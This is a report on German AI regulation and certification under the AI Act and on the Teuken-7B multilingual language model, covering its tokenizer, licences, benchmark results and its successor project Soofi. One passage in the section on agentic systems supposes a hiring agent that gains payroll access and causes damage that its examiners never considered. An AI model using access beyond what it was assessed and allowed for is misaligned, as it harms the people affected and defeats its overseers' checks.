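German authorities have tasks other than certification. In July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the states, cleared the law that implements the AI Act in Germany. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband welcomes the law's plan to concentrate market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Market surveillance means checking products that are already on sale and acting against those that break the rules. The federal government also launched a German AI safety institute in Berlin on 31 August 2026 (*Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den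 Start*, 2026). The institute works on AI safety and does not replace the accredited bodies that certify vendors' products.

### Legal and commercial value

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the EU's AI Act to give companies more time before their high-risk systems must comply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain both the technical requirements and the provider's duty to put the system through a conformity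 assessment.

The amendment also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery law, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, like the vendor of hiring software, will be able to do the conformity assessment themselves. The main exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition, where providers may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications from the Commission. If they have not, or if no such standards or specifications exist, they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often also involves a notified body.

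A voluntary certificate does not replace any of this, so its value is mainly commercial. Buyers and consumers can rarely examine an AI system themselves, and a good certificate would help them compare products. Baeva and colleagues add that it can give companies more certainty about liability. Hesse reports a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, in which 73 percent considered voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. For safety tests, 55 percent put the most trust in independent testing organisations and 6 percent in manufacturers. However, the TÜV organisations sell such tests, and people who call a seal important may not be willing to pay more for a product that has one.

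Cost is a serious objection to certification, especially for small companies. Different uses carry different risks, so a vendor may need a separate examination for each. Baeva and colleagues suggest covering sufficiently similar uses in one procedure. If a company has many non-critical systems, they would certify its development process, since testing every product would be too expensive. In a June 2024 press release, Poretschkin proposes automating as much of the testing as possible (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2024). This should make searching for weaknesses much cheaper, but people still have to decide which groups to protect and which gaps to accept.

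Certificates can also give false assurance. Baeva and colleagues cite a study of sustainability labels in German online shops, where only 14 percent of the labelled products had a credible seal from an independent tester. Two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had invented. AI certificates could become just as unreliable, and *Fairwashing* (2026), in the trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, already mocks the idea of an "all fair" certificate in three easy steps. The job-ranking software could qualify for such a certificate under a convenient definition of fairness.

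As a remedy, Baeva and colleagues propose publishing the criteria, the test methods and the names of the examining organisations. This should work fairly well for an employer buying the software, but it helps applicants less, who usually cannot refuse to be ranked by it.

Some systems also change after the test. The catalog relies on monitoring to catch this, but a certificate also needs a rule for when it stops being valid. Baeva and colleagues recommend a new certification whenever a change creates new risks, including a change in the system's surroundings. For example, a driver assistance system may fail to recognise a new type of vehicle even though its software has not changed. Certification is less developed in some industries. Gannamaneni, Gala and colleagues (2024) explain in *KIEZ 4.0*, the final report of a project in which IAIS took part, that existing aviation certification did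 not cover systems based on machine learning at all.

These replies are enough to justify certifying a particular version of a product for a particular use, with published criteria and an expiry date. A general seal for "trustworthy AI" would be much harder to defend.

### Systems that plan and act

AI systems that use tools, make decisions and control processes make testing and conformity assessment harder. At the closing event of Certified AI, the partners discussed how to adapt both to such systems, but IAIS has not announced a finished method.

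In the weakness search, each picture of a face is a separate test with a known correct answer. An agent that reads job applications, asks candidates for missing documents and books interviews would be harder to test, because every action affects what the agent sees next and an early mistake can affect later steps. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences. A tester would have to describe whole tasks by their properties, such as which tools are available or whether a candidate gives contradictory answers. The tester would also have to check the final result and look for forbidden actions at every step.

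The use also becomes harder to define. Baeva and colleagues noted in 2023 that large language models have no fixed area of use, and that nobody can meaningfully certify them without considering the context. An agent built on such a model can move into a new context whenever its operator connects another tool. If the hiring agent gained access to the payroll system, it could do kinds of damage that the original examiners had no reason to consider, even though its model had not changed.

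## OpenGPT-X and the Teuken-7B language model

IAIS helped build Teuken-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that first came out in November 2024. The model was the result of OpenGPT-X, a German research project to develop a large open-source language model for research and industry in Europe's many languages. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with about 14 million euros from the federal economics ministry, according to TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024).

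IAIS and its sister institute Fraunhofer IIS led the ten partners. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre, provided the supercomputer, and TU Dresden provided further infrastructure and worked on the evaluation. The other partners were the AI research centre DFKI, the cloud provider IONOS, the AI company Aleph Alpha, the claims-processing company ControlExpert, the broadcaster WDR and the industry association KI Bundesverband. IAIS also built a good part of the model. It supplied nine of the 15 people on the data team and three of the six core contributors to training, according to the team list in OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4*.

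The partners advertised Teuken-7B as multilingual, open and European. Each claim is partly true.

### Multilingual

The OpenGPT-X team trained Teuken-7B from scratch on all 24 official EU languages. Most developers of multilingual models had added additional languages late in training, according to *Multilingual and Open Source*, Fraunhofer IAIS's press release for the first version. The team trained version 0.4 on 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 40 percent were English, about 50 percent came from the other 23 languages, and the rest were code.

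Version 0.6 of Teuken-7B was trained on 6 trillion tokens. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) report in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* that 41.7 percent of the training data is English, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. English, German, French and Spanish together make up about two thirds. Irish accounts for 0.01 percent, or about 600 million tokens.

The next stage of training, instruction tuning, teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. For the commercial version 0.4, the team used 210,176 examples. Three quarters were in English or German, and none were in Croatian or Latvian. The model was trained in 24 languages, but the amount of training varied greatly between them.

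Ali and colleagues originally planned to stop training at 3 trillion tokens. At 2.85 trillion, they trained one copy of the model to the 3 trillion mark on the original mixture and another on FineWeb-EDU, a collection of educational web pages in English. The second copy did 3 percent better on average across languages, so good English text had improved the model's Finnish and Estonian too. The share of non-English text in the training data is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles other languages.

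### The tokenizer

A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. If its developers fit it mostly to English, it keeps English words whole and chops German or Finnish ones into many pieces. The usual measure of this is **fertility**, the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

The OpenGPT-X team trained its own tokenizer on an equal number of documents from each of the 24 languages. They compared it with other tokenizers on 2,000 sentences translated into every language. Its fertility, the average number of tokens per word, was similar or lower in 19 of the 24 languages, with the clearest advantage in languages with long or complex words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian.

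Teuken-7B can handle 4,096 tokens at once, including its answer, so the space left after a long document depends on the tokenizer's fertility, the average number of tokens it produces per word. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) found fertilities of 1.4 to 1.9 for German and six other widely spoken languages in current models. To take two illustrative values from that range, a tokenizer with a fertility of 1.9 would turn a 2,000-word German contract into 3,800 tokens, leaving 296 for the instructions and a summary. One with a fertility of 1.6 would produce 3,200 tokens, leaving 896.

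The shorter version also requires less computation. Most of the model's computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so it falls by about 16 percent. The computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of that number, so it falls by about 29 percent.

Fertility is a fair way to compare two tokenizers on the same language, but less fair for comparing languages, because some, such as Finnish, need fewer words to say the same thing. The Finnish word *talossanikin*, for example, means "in my house too". Hakimov and colleagues found 2.6 to 3.1 tokens per word for Finnish and several other smaller languages, about twice the figure for English. They tested nine models in 30 languages, and the median non-English language cost 31 percent more to run than English. They conclude that no provider they tested designs its vocabulary for all 24 EU languages. The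 tokenizer may now be the most relevant part of OpenGPT-X, since it addressed a problem that newer models still have.

### Open

The licence depends on the version, as Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X* and the model cards show. "Base" means a model without instruction tuning.

| Version of Teuken-7B | Training tokens | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-research 0.4 | 4 trillion | Research only |
| Instruct-commercial 0.4 | 4 trillion | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
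| Base 0.4 | 4 trillion | Available on request |
| Instruct 0.6 and base 0.6 | 6 trillion | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial use only |

A company can build products on the older version 0.4 but not on the better version 0.6. For version 0.4, the partners explained that some instruction-tuning datasets cannot be used commercially, so they left these out of the commercial release. That reason cannot apply to the base model of version 0.6, which had no instruction tuning. Version 0.6 would not qualify as open source under the usual definition, which does not allow a ban on commercial use.

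Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of every version except base 0.4. Ali and colleagues describe the data mixture and list the 60 web crawls they used. Collections such as FineWeb-EDU are public, but the partners do not appear to have released the finished training corpus. The training code was a modified version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's published software. The paper's software section describes the changes but does not link to a public copy of the modified code.

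Teuken-7B is best described as a well-documented open-weight model. Some later European projects were more open. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which also covers all 24 official EU languages, released its multilingual web data and training code along with the weights.

### European

The team trained the model on JUWELS, the supercomputer in Jülich. Training took 812,321 GPU hours, which would be about 33 days on 1,024 GPUs, the most the team used. Public European institutions decided what went into the model and ran the training, but they depended on processors and original training software from NVIDIA, an American company.

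A company that runs Teuken-7B on its own computers can keep confidential documents in-house, and no supplier can switch the model off or alter it unnoticed. This also helps assessors, because their test results remain valid for that exact copy, whereas the provider of an online model may suddenly replace it.

In the 2024 press release, Bernhard Grill, the director of Fraunhofer IIS, suggested that companies in fields such as medicine and car manufacturing could use the technology to avoid "black box" components. But a downloaded neural network is still a black box in the sense that matters for safety, because its owner can inspect all seven billion parameters and still not know why, for example, it left a drug out of a summary.

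OpenGPT-X also states in its model card that Teuken-7B's answers reflect European values better than those of English-centric models, which IAIS infers from the mix of languages. None of the tests in the technical paper measures values. The partners could have tested the claim by asking Teuken-7B and an English-centric model questions from European opinion surveys and comparing both sets of answers with the public's.

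### Test results

Ali and colleagues compared version 0.6 with other models of up to 8 billion parameters, using four tests translated into 21 languages. ARC consists of science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. The tests did not cover the remaining three of the 24 languages, Croatian, Irish and Maltese, two of which had the least training text.

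| Average score in 21 languages (%) | All four tests | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B instruct 0.6 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 |
| Salamandra 7B (Barcelona) | 54.3 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Teuken-7B commercial 0.4 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 52.7 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 |

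Version 0.6 came first, but it led Llama by only 0.7 points and would have been slightly behind without TruthfulQA. The 2024 press release put the research variant of version 0.4 in first place by averaging ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. It left out MMLU, the test on which Teuken-7B is weakest. With MMLU included, the slightly weaker commercial variant falls behind both Llama and Salamandra.

A breakdown by language supports the multilingual claim better. Llama averaged 62.3 percent to Teuken-7B's 59.8 in the six most widely spoken languages tested, but Teuken-7B led by 55.9 to 53.8 in the 15 less widely spoken ones. Teuken-7B was weak in mathematics and programming, and its developers advise against using it for either.

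Teuken-7B did well on toxicity. Ali and colleagues gave the models prompts that tend to provoke offensive replies, in five languages, and rated the answers with an automatic tool. The probability of a toxic answer was 7.6 percent for Teuken-7B, 10.6 percent for the next best model, Bloomz, and 17.3 percent for Llama. Bloomz had a lower average toxicity score than Teuken-7B, though. The developers attribute Teuken-7B's result to instruction tuning and data filtering, which included an extra filter against adult content for the last 2 trillion tokens. They report no test of whether the model treats groups of people differently, although fairness is the first dimension in IAIS's catalog.

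These competitors date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent comparison comes from the successor project, Soofi. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) tested its model, Soofi S, against 15 other base models. They report that Soofi S beat all the models from European sovereignty projects, including Teuken-7B. On the German tests, Soofi S averaged 85.3 percent, compared with 79.4 for the Swiss model Apertus 70B and 87.6 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above because the tests and settings differ.

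Hakimov and colleagues lacked the time and money to test Teuken-7B, but their results suggest how hard the competition has become. They had models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden terms. In every official EU language, both commercial models beat all seven open-weight ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 in Maltese, about the same as in English. Apertus-1.5-8B, the open-weight model closest to Teuken-7B in size, scored 2.3 in Maltese and 16.0 on average. In 2026, control and cost are much stronger arguments for a model like Teuken-7B than quality.

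### Users and the successor project

Few people seem to use Teuken-7B. The download site Hugging Face listed 898 downloads of the commercial version in one month. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* showed 34 downloads of that version, and the site listed one model derived from it. Download counts are a rough measure, since one copy can serve a whole company. But no named company or authority appears to have published an account of using the model in its work.

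IAIS has continued this research in Soofi, which the federal economics ministry funded with 20 million euros until the end of July 2026 (KI Bundesverband, 2025). Nicolas Flores-Herr of IAIS is the technical project lead (Fraunhofer IIS, *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*), and three researchers from IAIS and the Lamarr Institute led the technical work on the model, Soofi S. The project originally aimed for around 100 billion parameters (L3S Research Center, *SOOFI Launches*). Soofi S has about 30 billion and uses some 3 billion for each token. The team trained it in Munich on 27 trillion tokens. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* gave September 2026 as the planned release date. In July, the project was still limiting the model to trials with industry partners.

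Soofi S concentrates on German and English, so it does not continue OpenGPT-X's attempt to serve all 24 languages. Its team is more open about the training data. People outside the project soon examined one of the published datasets and found reworded questions from GPQA, a difficult science test that the team had used to evaluate the model. Droste and colleagues confirmed the error, withdrew the affected results and recalculated the averages. Their own monitoring had missed it because the GPQA score rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, much as it would have if the model had become better at science. Outsiders cannot check Teuken-7B in the same way because they do not have its finished corpus.

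### Assessing a model without a fixed use

IAIS does not appear to have published an assessment of Teuken-7B using its own catalog. Neither its page on the model nor the technical paper mentions one. On the page, IAIS states that the model does not have to comply with the AI Act until August 2027 because it was on the market before August 2025. This transition period is not evidence that the model is trustworthy.

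The catalog is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because an assessor starts from a description of the use and rates the damage a failure could cause there. IAIS suggests using Teuken-7B for chatbots, summarising and generating texts, and extracting information. The need for fairness is low if it summarises canteen menus, but the same model can keep women from being hired if it summarises CVs and leaves out relevant experience more often for them.

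The criteria also depend on the use. Demographic parity compares the shares of men and women whom hiring software shortlists, but a language model cannot shortlist applicants until a developer adds instructions, a cut-off and perhaps a recruiter to review the results. Two vendors could build hiring software on Teuken-7B with very different gaps between men and women. IAIS also encourages companies to train the model further on their own data, after which the model in use is no longer the one that an assessor examined.

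Testing every use in advance is impossible. Summarising, generating and extracting text in 24 languages already make 72 combinations, without counting different types of document, such as menus and CVs. Some evidence about the model, such as the description of its training data, can also be used to assess products built on it. The toxicity results are a useful starting point for a German customer service chatbot, but they do not cover Finnish.

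IAIS could still have picked a single application, such as summarising German CVs, built it on Teuken-7B and published the full assessment. It had the catalog, the training data and the people who had trained the model. The researchers in Graz had much less to work with when they assessed an art installation whose developers were no longer working on it. A published example would have shown companies which of the model developers' test results they can reuse and which tests they have to repeat for their own product.
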